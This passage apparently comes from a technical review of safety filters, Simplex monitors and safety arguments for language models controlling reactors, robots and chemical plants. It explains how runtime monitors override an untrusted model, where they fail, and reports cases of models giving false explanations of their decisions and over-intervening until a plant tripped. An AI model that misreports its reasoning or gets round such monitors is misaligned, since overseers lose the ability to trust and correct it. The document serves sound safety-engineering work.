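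For the reactor, b(x) = 8 − |x|, the margin before the limit. With α(r) = r, the condition requires the next margin to be at least zero, which gives the limits of 6.18 and 7.09. With α(r) = r/2, the margin may at most halve each minute, so the filter intervenes sooner, at 4.67 degrees for HEAT and 6.33 for HOLD. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) notes that some earlier conditions never let the margin shrink, which is too restrictive well inside the safe set. In the reactor, such a rule would forbid HOLD at one degree.

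Among the acceptable commands, the filter picks the one closest to the command u_des that the model proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to the barrier condition

With α(r) = r, the filter changes a request for HEAT to HOLD at 6.5 degrees and to COOL at 7.5 degrees. If the heater and cooler were continuously variable, the filter at 7.5 degrees would replace +1 with −0.45, the mildest cooling that meets the safety condition. This optimisation is usually quick, but finding a valid b is hard because a set that looks safe may contain states from which no command can prevent a violation.

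### Reachability, prediction and Simplex

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by working backwards from every forbidden state, much as the reactor calculation worked back from 9 degrees to 8. The method requires a plant model and a grid over all possible states. With 100 grid points per quantity, the grid for a plant with six quantities has a trillion points. Once the set has been found, checking a command against it takes little computation.

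A predictive safety filter avoids this computation by planning at every step. It needs a plant model, a solver fast enough to finish within each step, and a small invariant set in which a simple controller is known to work. The filter accepts a command if it can find a backup plan that leads from the resulting state into the small set without breaking a limit. If it finds no new plan, it can follow the one from an earlier step, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes.

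Suppose the backup plan for a warm reactor is to apply COOL until the deviation falls to one degree, where a simple threshold rule can hold it. If the plan can last at most ten minutes, the filter permits HOLD only at deviations up to 4.6 degrees, because a warmer reactor might not cool to one degree in time. At 20 minutes the limit is 6.1 degrees, and at 40 minutes it is 6.95, close to the 7.09 of the full set. A longer horizon therefore gives the language model more freedom but requires more computation.

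The Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers instead of correcting single commands. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture has a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

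The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the set of recoverable states by the farthest the state can move in one time step. Within 8 degrees, the reactor moves outwards by at most 2 degrees a minute, so the safe controller would take over at 6 degrees. This rule is stricter than necessary, since HOLD is harmless at 6.5 degrees, but it lets the monitor decide without examining the proposed label.

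Simplex normally requires engineers to verify the safe controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace this step, so a neural network can serve as the fallback. However, the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the safe controller run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If the reactor's filter crashed for one minute at 7.9 degrees and the model answered HEAT, the temperature would reach 9.7 degrees even without a disturbance.

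### Where the filter gets its measurements

The filter's rules apply to the true temperature, but the filter has only a sensor reading. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 degrees, a reading of 6.59 could mean a true deviation of 7.09. The limits on the reading therefore drop to 6.59 for HOLD and 5.68 for HEAT. COOL remains safe up to a true deviation of 8, so the set is still invariant.

The filter can tolerate large sensor errors if their bound is known. It can keep the reactor within 8 degrees with a sensor error of up to about 6.6 degrees, although it would then permit only one label at almost every reading. With a larger error, some readings could come from either a reactor that needs COOL or one that needs HEAT, and no label is safe for both.

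The guarantee fails if the filter relies on the language model's reading of the temperature and the error in that reading has no bound. Suppose the true deviation is 7.9 degrees, but the model misreads a log and reports 5.0. The filter then allows HEAT, and the deviation rises to 9.7. If the model makes the same mistake again, the deviation reaches 11.7 and the reactor is lost, although the filter applied its rules correctly both times. Clamping the target made the supervised loop safe, but clamping the reading does not help here, because a reading limited to between −8 and 8 can still be wrong by 16 degrees.

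A filter therefore needs to get the thermometer reading without going through the language model. The model can still use notes and logs to choose a label, because the filter doesn't depend on that label being correct. If the language model is the only source of a safety-critical quantity, engineers can claim at most a probability that the system is safe, based on the model's measured error rates.

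### A filter for robots that a language model directs

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) built a filter without writing equations for the robot. GPT-4o received a wheeled robot's position, distance readings and distance to a goal, and proposed speeds and turning rates for the next three steps. The software used 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space to compute a region containing every position the robot could reach under that plan. If the region overlapped an obstacle, the software adjusted the plan. If the adjustment failed, the robot followed its previous safe plan, which included a way to brake to a stop.

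The researchers prove that the robot stays safe whatever plan GPT-4o writes. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses them instantly and can always brake within a fixed number of steps, and that noise is bounded. It also assumes a Lipschitz bound on the robot's response to commands, but not on the language model. The researchers estimate the Lipschitz bound from recorded data, which can miss the robot's sharpest response, so this assumption would probably fail with the least warning.

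The simulated robot hit nothing in tests with three and five obstacles, and a small real vehicle also reached its goal safely. The results table gives computing times but not the number of runs, so the proof is better evidence than the tests. GPT-4o was sensitive to the wording of the prompt and sometimes failed to produce a workable plan. Under the theorem, such a failure can stop the robot from reaching its goal but cannot cause a collision.

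### Filters for vision-language-action models

Robot arms among household objects are harder to protect, because the filter must first identify what to avoid. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. A separate vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, a detector locates it in the images, and depth cameras supply the points for an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. The barrier function measures the gap between the ellipsoids, and the filter changes each movement as little as possible to keep them apart.

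This filter fits the obstacle's ellipsoid once, at the start, so the ellipsoid becomes outdated if the obstacle moves. Two other filters track obstacles as they move. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one attention head in π0.5 reliably indicates which object the arm is about to approach. Their filter reads that head at every step, treats all other objects as obstacles and tracks their positions. The filter in Agarwal's *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tracks one hazard by the motion of its pixels and uses five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm rather than only the hand.

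| Filter | Obstacles in the simulation | Runs with a collision, without → with the filter | Task success, without → with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Static | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving (average of four task groups) | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal | Static or moving (average of six conditions) | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

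All three filters prevent more than half of the collisions, with little or no loss in task success on average. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate rose, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked an obstacle in front of the object it was supposed to pick up. The result seems robust, since Agarwal reran their code on the same static scenes and found collisions in 30.8% of runs. Agarwal counts any movement of the hazard by more than a millimetre as a collision. If only recorded contacts count, collisions fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A real arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it.

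These figures are measurements, and a collision rate of 27% does not guarantee safety. Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never hits the obstacle, but their proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. Park and colleagues simplify the condition that separates the ellipsoids and call the result "a practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate". Agarwal limits the formal claim to a fixed hazard, exact measurements and continuous corrections, and presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

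Hu and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions mainly to perception, along with contacts by unguarded parts of the arm. Better perception alone would not eliminate collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved farthest, Agarwal's filter had a collision rate of 22.4%, which fell only to 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the arm's links move and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. If it finds no acceptable command, it executes the original one. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm instead, which is usually safer, although a moving object can still hit a stationary arm.

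### When the plant model is wrong

With a filter, safety depends on the accuracy of the plant model instead of on the language model. In the reactor, a small error in the plant model is enough to break the guarantee. If deviations grow by 12% a minute instead of the modeled 10%, COOL can overcome the worst disturbance only up to 6.67 degrees. The filter would still permit HOLD at 7 degrees, and the reactor might never return. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

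One remedy is to design for a range of models. If engineers know only that the growth is at most 12%, they can keep the reactor within 6.67 degrees by allowing HEAT up to 4.88 and HOLD up to 5.77. Another is to leave some control power unused. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which an unexpected disturbance only enlarges the invariant set. For example, if the filter is set to keep the reactor within 7 degrees instead of 8, and the disturbance turns out to be 0.25 instead of 0.2, the deviation stays within 7.05. With the set at its maximum of 8, the same disturbance could push the reactor to 8.05 and then steadily further away, even under constant COOL.

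Wabersich and Zeilinger add a recovery mode that always has a solution and steers the state back to where the original filter works. This mode cannot provide more cooling than the equipment can deliver. Relying on a plant model is still usually better than relying on assumptions about the language model, because engineers can measure how fast a reactor heats up and estimate the error, but nobody knows how to do the same for a language model's response to every possible prompt.

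### Sets too small for useful work

A safety filter is useful only if it leaves the model some choice of output. The reactor's filter leaves all three labels available up to 6.18 degrees, so it would rarely override a competent model. But if the disturbance could reach 0.9 degrees, no invariant set would exist, and engineers would need a stronger or more finely adjustable cooler before any filter could help.

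A safety filter interferes more with a robot's task when it requires more clearance from obstacles. Hafez and colleagues compared their method with a filter that looks only one step ahead. The simpler filter had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles, while theirs allowed it within 0.1 metres. Average success rates can also hide this interference. In Agarwal's static scenes, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with the filter, while successes elsewhere kept the overall success rate about the same. In one of Park and colleagues' task groups with moving obstacles, success fell from 86.5% to 66.5%. This may be a good trade when the hazard is fragile or dangerous, since failing the task does less harm than breaking something.

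### Unlisted dangers and wrong goals

The reactor's filter limits only the temperature. It would not intervene if a sequence of permitted labels raised the pressure too far, because its model of the reactor does not include pressure. It would also let the language model keep the reactor 6 degrees too hot all year, which might ruin every batch without breaking a limit.

A robot's safety filter can guard the wrong object. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name and protected a different object. The average collision rate was the same as with correct names, so no one could have detected the problem from that rate alone.

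The list of dangers may itself come from a language model. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a driver's instructions into a safe set for a simulated car. The researchers prove that a conventional filter then keeps the expected probability of staying in that set above a chosen level, provided the car starts out safe enough. But the proof takes the set as given, so if the language model specified a lane a metre too wide, the filter would enforce that wider lane.

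This objection is correct. A filter guarantees only that the plant stays within limits that people have chosen and checked, which covers overheating but not every way of running a reactor badly. Engineers should therefore set the fixed physical limits, and the language model should only be allowed to tighten them.

### Safe but stuck

A filtered plant can stay safe forever without reaching its target. If the model outputs HEAT every minute and there are no disturbances, the reactor climbs from the target to 7.7 degrees in six minutes. The filter then forces COOL until the temperature drops below 7.09, and turns the next HEAT into HOLD. This cycle repeats indefinitely, with the reactor moving between 6.8 and 7.8 degrees.

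Adding a safety filter can stop a plant from reaching its target, even when the controller alone would bring it there from any starting state. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the filtered plant can come to rest on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the controller's push towards the target. The plant can also cycle or, if the safe set is unbounded, drift away without limit. For plants with two state variables, an unsafe region of finite size creates at least one resting point on the boundary. Sometimes the plant stops there only from special starting states, but in one of the paper's examples some resting points attract nearby states whichever stabilising controller the engineer chooses.

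Tuning the filter can rule out some of this behaviour, and Mestres and colleagues give conditions that prevent cycles in plants with two quantities. Simplex offers a more direct solution for the reactor, in which the monitor can give control to the threshold rule after several overrides in a row. If there are no disturbances, the rule brings the temperature from 7.7 degrees to within 0.7 in about 15 minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control to the untrusted controller only when the system is safe and stable again.

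### Overrides that hide a failing model

An operator who checks only whether the reactor has stayed within 8 degrees of the target would see nothing wrong with a model that always answers HEAT. The operator could find the problem in the filter's log, which would record an override every minute. A competent controller keeps the reactor within about 0.7 degrees, so even one override at 6.18 would be a reason to investigate.

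Counting overrides is less informative when they are routine. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all movements, mainly because of where the objects were. With a faster, less exact version of the robot's model, the filtered system's task success fell by 4.2 percentage points, but the share of corrected movements hardly changed. Engineers therefore need to track task success as well as overrides.

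Overrides can also make the model perform worse. Hu and colleagues saw their filter lift the arm over an obstacle to heights that were rare in the training data. At those heights, the model sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to its task. Agarwal points out that the model plans several movements at a time and does not observe the filter's corrections until its next plan. Reporting each correction to the model might help, but a language model's response to such reports would also need testing.

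## What experiments with language models as controllers have measured

In a typical experiment, a language model has to hold a temperature near a target for a few hours, and researchers measure the average error. Good runs alone cannot prove stability, which must hold for every starting state and disturbance in a stated set. Suppose a model applies the threshold rule to the reactor up to 5 degrees above the target but answers HEAT beyond that. If the reactor starts within 5 degrees of the target, it settles to within about 0.7 degrees and never reaches the range where the model fails. A thousand such trials would all give good results, but a reactor that starts 5.1 degrees above the target passes 10 degrees above it in three minutes.

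### Holding a temperature

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used GPT-4o to control a real miniature greenhouse, an acrylic box half a metre wide with a 100-watt heater, a fan and a live plant. In the simplest variant, the prompt gave only the current, target and outside temperatures. In other variants, GPT-4o could query a database of earlier runs or test candidate settings on a prediction model.

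All the variants followed a changing target, and the extra tools affected how the model ran the heater more than how accurately it tracked the target. The prompt-only model used a few heater levels and produced fairly smooth temperatures. With the database, the model mostly kept the heater either off or at full power. With a predictor, it tried more levels, but in some variants the temperature still oscillated near the target.

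The evidence the paper prints for individual decisions shows that some were mistakes. In one case a database query never ran, but the model's explanation still cited "historical data". The model set the heater to 75% with the fan on, although the fan cools the box and the box was already 2.6 degrees too cold. In another case the target was 30 °C, and the predictor gave 30.08 °C for full power and 28.93 °C for 80%. The model chose 80%, and its explanation was that this came closest to 30. The paper presents this choice as a success, although the prediction for full power was closer to the target.

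*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on what appears to be a simulation of the same box, with a decision every minute for about six hours. Qwen-3, with 14 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.086 °C. The two smallest models left the fan on and the heater low while the box was several degrees too cold.

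Mistral 7B lagged 15 to 20 minutes behind the target but kept its average error below 1 °C. When prompted to prioritize minimal heater use, it almost stopped heating and the error rose to 6.5 °C. Even Qwen-3 often overshot and undershot the target unless it could test its plans on a prediction model, so a low average error does not rule out oscillation.

### Latency and the paused simulator

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used two small heaters, with a fan blowing on one of them, and asked a model to keep their average temperature at a target. Software checked each proposed command and prompted the model again if the command failed the check. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. Meanwhile the heaters kept running on the old command, so the temperatures drifted from what the model had predicted. This led to more prompting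 and more delay.

Room conditions and starting temperatures also varied, which made the runs hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore moved to a simulator with a fixed planning interval of 30 seconds and paused it while the model worked. This made the tests repeatable but removed the effect of latency. The longest decision in the simulator tests took 93 seconds, during which the simulated heaters did not cool. With the heat capacity and heat losses given in the prompt, a real heater left alone for that long would close nearly 60% of the gap to its resting temperature.

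Even with the pause, the language models did worse than a PID controller, the standard industrial type, which responds to the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In the simulator, the PID controller's average error was 0.21 degrees, compared with 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o. On the real heaters, it was 0.76, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. The paper calls the performance similar, but GPT-3.5's error in the simulator was about three times the PID controller's.

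Some of the models' errors came from incorrect physics. In one series of predictions, the model's estimate was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they may take longer to answer if they reason at length.

This plant also can't test whether a model can stabilise a system, because no sequence of permitted commands can make its temperature run away. The software limits each heater to 0.3 watts, and at that power heat losses hold it to about 16 degrees above room temperature.

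### Chatter from a rule written in English

A language model can also carry out a control rule that an engineer has written in words. Researchers tried this on a simulated oven with a target of 150 °C. They prompted a locally run Llama model to switch the heater on below 140 °C, off above 160 °C and otherwise repeat its last action. The software accepted only 0 or 1 and always took the top-scoring token. In the main run, the model made the same decisions as a coded version of the rule, and each switched the heater 20 times.

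The researchers then removed the memory of the last action and used a single threshold at 150 °C. The number of switches rose to 58, although the oven spent 92% of its time between 140 and 160 °C, up from 70%. Such rapid switching, called chatter, wears out equipment. But a coded thermostat with a single threshold would chatter too, so the test shows the value of hysteresis but little about language models. A minimum dwell time would also have limited the switching.

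### Does greedy decoding make a controller analysable?

Greedy decoding means always taking the top-scoring token. Apart from rounding effects, the same prompt then gives the same label. This removes one source of variation, but it may not be enough to justify using control theory to analyse the controller as a fixed function.

However, repeatability does not limit how the label changes between neighbouring inputs. A model could answer COOL at 6.4 degrees, HEAT at 6.5 and COOL at 6.6 every time. Tests at only 6.4 and 6.6 would miss the error at 6.5.

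Analysis becomes possible when there are few enough prompts to test them all. If the reactor's prompt contains one of 201 readings and one of three previous labels, there are 603 possible prompts. An engineer could run them all and compare the answers with a coded rule. If every answer matched, the proof for the coded rule would also cover that version of the model, provided that no two labels had nearly equal scores. The engineer could then store the 603 answers and leave the model out of the control loop.

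The list of possible prompts soon becomes too long to test in full. The greenhouse prompt contains three temperatures. If each can take 151 values (a range of 15 degrees in steps of a tenth), there are 3.4 million possible prompts, which would take 40 days to test at one per second. With steps of a hundredth of a degree, testing would take more than a century.

Greedy decoding can also make an error permanent. If a model slightly prefers the wrong label at some temperature, greedy decoding will choose that label every time, whereas random sampling will often choose the right one. An experiment in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* (Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues) is consistent with this. Every five minutes, a language model chose which of four trained controllers should run a simulated heat pump. The researchers tested 77 combinations of sampling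 temperature and a cut-off for unlikely tokens, each for five simulated days.

Llama-3.1-8B scored about 198 to 200 points at sampling temperatures of 0.2 or less and up to 206 at 1.2. The standard deviation between days was 15 to 25 points, so the difference is only suggestive. When Mistral-7B blended the actions of two controllers instead of choosing one, low temperatures worked best. Engineers therefore need to test different temperatures rather than assume that zero is best.

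Higher temperatures also produced more malformed replies, up to 6% of requests. At a temperature of 0.6, Llama's blending replies were all in the required format, but the software still had to use its fallback controller in up to 8.5% of steps, probably because the blending weights broke the rules in the prompt.

If decoding is greedy and the simulator is deterministic, ten runs from the same start are identical and count as one trial. Only a run with a different start or disturbance counts as a new trial.

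### Supervising conventional controllers

The results look better when the model supervises other controllers. Demirel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 supervise four heat-pump controllers on ten simulated days, and it scored 5.1% more than the best of the four did alone. They compared the two on matching days, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 5 to 18 points. But the prompt listed the immediate reward that each controller's proposed action would earn, and the paper gives no result for the obvious baseline, a line of code that always picks the action with the highest listed reward.

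In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested recovery from equipment faults in a simulated chemical reactor run by PID controllers. After each fault, a language model proposed new targets for the controllers, and a simulation checked them before use. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 10 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 4, and further prompting did not fix any of GPT-4o-mini's failures. A run counted as a failure if the model used up its attempts and a fallback policy took over, even if the plant kept running, so the scores do not measure how often the plant was safe.

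In a second plant, with four mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 faulty runs correctly and GPT-4o-mini handled 41. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that it needed, but it often switched on a degraded pump that it should have left off.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the most demanding trial so far, which also used the newest models. The trial used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that is unstable without control. Basic controllers ran the valves. After an alarm, or at least every two hours, the language model could change a target, start a prepared procedure or switch on additional control loops. Each accepted action took effect after a fixed delay of three minutes in plant time.

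The experiment covered 13 scenarios, each run with three sequences of measurement noise. With only the basic controllers, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash prevented every trip, but so did the full conventional control system and a script of nine alarm rules. Sonnet-5 at low effort had one trip, and GLM-5.2 had two. In a separate set of 64 disturbances, switching on the override loops at the first decision prevented every trip, so preventing trips is weak evidence of reasoning.

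The models did better than the script in other ways. Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with the right diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, against 3 for the script. Production averaged 999 to 1,058 cubic metres under the models, 961 under the script and 1,123 under full conventional control.

The models' main weakness was that they intervened too often. They acted in 40 of the 60 runs where the plant would have recovered unaided. In one of these, GLM-5.2 took five actions over several hours, which drained a vessel and tripped the plant at 16.5 hours. Each action had passed a six-hour simulation that started from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance, so poor state estimation was not to blame. A six-hour forecast without a trip does not show that the plant ends in an invariant set, and the harm from several acceptable actions can build up later.

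The format of the prompt also affected control error. Sonnet-5 left one product 13.6 percentage points off target when the prompt listed the target and measured product grade separately, but the error fell to 0.2 percentage points when the prompt also stated the difference between them.

### Repeats, rivals and real plants

Kara, Mate and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, made a similar comparison on two simulated computer networks. Small open models took 1 to 45 seconds per decision, while expert rules took about 2 milliseconds. In one network, one model had lower packet loss than the rules but used 12% more energy. In the other, validity checks rejected 90% of that model's proposed actions.

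| Experiment | Plant | Time between decisions | Repeats | Conventional rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | Real greenhouse box | Readings every minute | One run shown per variant | None |
| Østensen and colleagues | Box, probably simulated | 1 minute | One run shown per setting | None |
| Vyas and Mercangöz | Two heaters, real and simulated | 30 seconds in the simulator | One score per controller | PID, more accurate in both |
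| Demirel and colleagues | Simulated house | 5 minutes | 10 days | Four learned controllers, all worse than GPT-4.1 |
| Vyas and colleagues | Simulated tanks and reactor | After a fault or at each stage | 10 per fault | None |
| Alhazmi | Simulated chemical works | 2 hours, or sooner after an alarm | 3 per scenario | Full control and alarm rules, no trips |
| Kara and colleagues | Two simulated networks | Each simulation step | 10 | Expert rules, better on some goals |

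The later experiments are better designed, with more repeats, more varied disturbances and stronger controllers for comparison. Where researchers included a well-designed conventional controller, it usually did at least as well as the language model on the main measure. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) fits this pattern. Alhazmi reports that its language model was better at reaching unusual targets but worse at rejecting disturbances than a conventional controller that plans ahead with a linear model. However, Alhazmi ran each model only once for each combination of scenario and noise, so the results do not show how much a model's own randomness affected them.

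None of these trials took place in a working industrial plant, and the Yokohama office is still the clearest case of live operation. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes language models that send commands to automation equipment, but it tests whether the loop works and the commands are correct, not how closely a process stays on target.

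## What a safety argument can claim

Whoever approves a plant for operation needs a safety argument as well as a record of good runs. A safety argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into premises and gives evidence for each. It should state in advance what finding would defeat each premise, so that operators know when the argument no longer applies.

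Suppose a language model picks one of the reactor's labels every minute, a safety filter checks the label, and a conventional threshold rule takes over if the model fails. The safety claim is that the reactor stays within 8 degrees of its target, with fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The performance claim is that it usually stays within one degree.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it | Claim it carries |
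|---|---|---|---|
| The plant model holds within 8 degrees of the target | Heating and cooling tests over the whole range, repeated as equipment ages | One minute in which the temperature moves further than the model allows | Safety |
| The filter's thermometer does not depend on the language model | A trace of every data path into the filter | Any route by which the model can change a reading or a limit | Safety |
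| The fallback is always available | Separate hardware and power, with regular tests | A failed test, or a part shared with the language model | Safety |
| Only HEAT, HOLD and COOL can reach the equipment | A check of the code that reads the model's output, and tests with malformed replies | Any other command that gets through | Safety |
| The software discards late answers | Tests with delayed replies | An old label that reaches the heater | Performance, or safety if the delay comes after the filter |
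| Measured error rates still hold | Fresh tests of the version, prompt and conditions in use | A new version, or more errors than the table predicts | Performance |

Operators can check the plant model every minute by computing the disturbance each reading implies, w = x(k+1) − 1.1x(k) − u(k). If the deviation goes from 5.0 to 5.9 degrees under HOLD, w is 0.4, twice the assumed maximum. If the thermometer is right, that one reading shows the premise is false, even if years of earlier readings fitted it.

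A fallback can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If it fails λ times an hour on average and engineers test it every T hours, it is unavailable for about λT/2 of the time. With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶, that is 0.9% with yearly tests and 0.07% with monthly ones. The fallback also has to suit the plant. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, lists switching off the power as one possible fallback. In the reactor, this would have the same effect as HOLD, and a deviation of one degree would grow past 8 degrees within 22 minutes.

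Late answers are dangerous only if the delay comes after the filter's check. Suppose the filter approves HEAT at 6.1 degrees, but the command waits in a queue for a minute while HOLD remains active. Under the worst disturbance, the reactor warms to 6.9 degrees, and the late HEAT then takes it to 8.8. If the filter is the last component before the heater, it checks HEAT against the current temperature and blocks the command.

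The language model's error rates don't affect the safety claim as long as engineers design the filter for constant use and count every dangerous failure of the filter as an accident. If they instead assume that the model will rarely propose a forbidden label, its error rates become a premise of the claim, and a much less reliable one than the others. For example, if the model proposes a forbidden label once a year and the filter misses one in 1,000, the accident rate is about 10⁻⁷ an hour. If an update makes the model propose one every day, the rate rises to 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 40 times the target.

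Peper and colleagues show how to weaken such a claim instead of abandoning it when conditions change. Their guarantee multiplies the probability that the old error table still covers the new conditions by the probability of safe operation if it does. If these were 70% and 99%, an engineer could claim only about 69% overall. That might be acceptable for a performance claim, but it is far too low for a reactor's safety.

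Engineers can add up the failure rates of the equipment. If the thermometer, the filter's computer and the cooler fail dangerously 3, 2 and 3 times per ten million hours, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, just within the target. A wrong plant model can't be added to this total, because it is wrong from the start and doesn't fail at random. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design or the way people work can remove it. If the evidence supports only 99% confidence in the plant model, the whole argument can't justify more than 99% confidence, however reliable the hardware is.

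### How much testing a claim needs

An operator might hope to do without the filter and show by testing alone that the language model is safe. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below a target, T must be long enough that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5% chance of passing:

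T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

A target of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour requires 3 million failure-free hours of testing, or 342 years. A system that makes one decision a minute would make 180 million decisions in that time. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

A hundred identical reactors could collect the required hours in about three and a half years, but a model update may restart the count, because the new version can fail where the old one did not. If the supplier updated the model twice a year, finishing before the next update would take nearly 700 reactors.

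Simulation is much faster. A thousand copies of the loop, each making one decision a second, would get through 180 million decisions in about two days. It is harder to make the simulated prompts resemble the real ones. Suppose one unusual wording in an operator's note causes a dangerous failure and turns up once in 100,000 hours. If the simulator never produces that wording, the test can run without a failure even though the true rate is ten times the target. Under TR 5469, engineers are expected to validate the simulation tools before relying on them.

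In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has passed a period of testing without failure and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running equally long again without failure. By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving s more hours after t failure-free hours is t/(t + s), so a 99% chance of a year without failure requires 99 years of failure-free operation first.

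Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs. This helps most if the programs fail independently, but testing whether they do at such low failure rates would take just as long as testing a single program's reliability. Their objection also applies to a vote among several AI models, which TR 5469 lists as an option. It may be even stronger for language models, because they often make the same mistakes as one another.

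Very reliable software may be possible, but the two papers show that the evidence for its reliability has to come mostly from something other than testing, such as a proof or a design simple enough to check completely. Engineers can check the reactor's filter completely because it has two pairs of temperature limits, but they can check the language model this way only if its prompts come from a short list.

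### What official texts say

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, level 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The reactor's target is therefore level 2. Software must also meet requirements for how engineers specify, write and check it, so a good failure record alone is not enough.

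The standard also bars engineers from claiming a dangerous-failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system that they did not develop as a safety system. Even 180 million correct decisions would therefore not let an operator claim 10⁻⁶ an hour for a language model used as an ordinary controller. Any further risk reduction has to come from a separate safety system. If that system fails on one demand in 100, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour.

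According to TR 5469, established safety standards do not yet cover AI properly, and some explicitly forbid it. The report suggests classifying each use by how much it can affect safety:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety system.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often it has to act.
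- **Level D:** the AI is so well separated that it has no effect on the safety function.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I, extra methods can fill the gaps for class II, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly in class II or III. A large language model that reads free text seems closer to class III. Class III technology has no known acceptable use at levels A to C, according to the report. At level D, ordinary safety methods are enough for every class.

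The reactor's language model would therefore be at level C if the argument relied on the model rarely needing the filter. Engineers could argue for level D if they completely separated the filter from the model and designed the filter for constant use. This is a strong practical reason to keep the model's error rates out of the safety claim.

TR 5469 also supports the use of filters. It recommends a robust architecture rather than relying only on better AI, and describes supervisors based on invariant sets and barrier functions. But it warns that overly simple limits can leave the AI doing little more than following the limiter.

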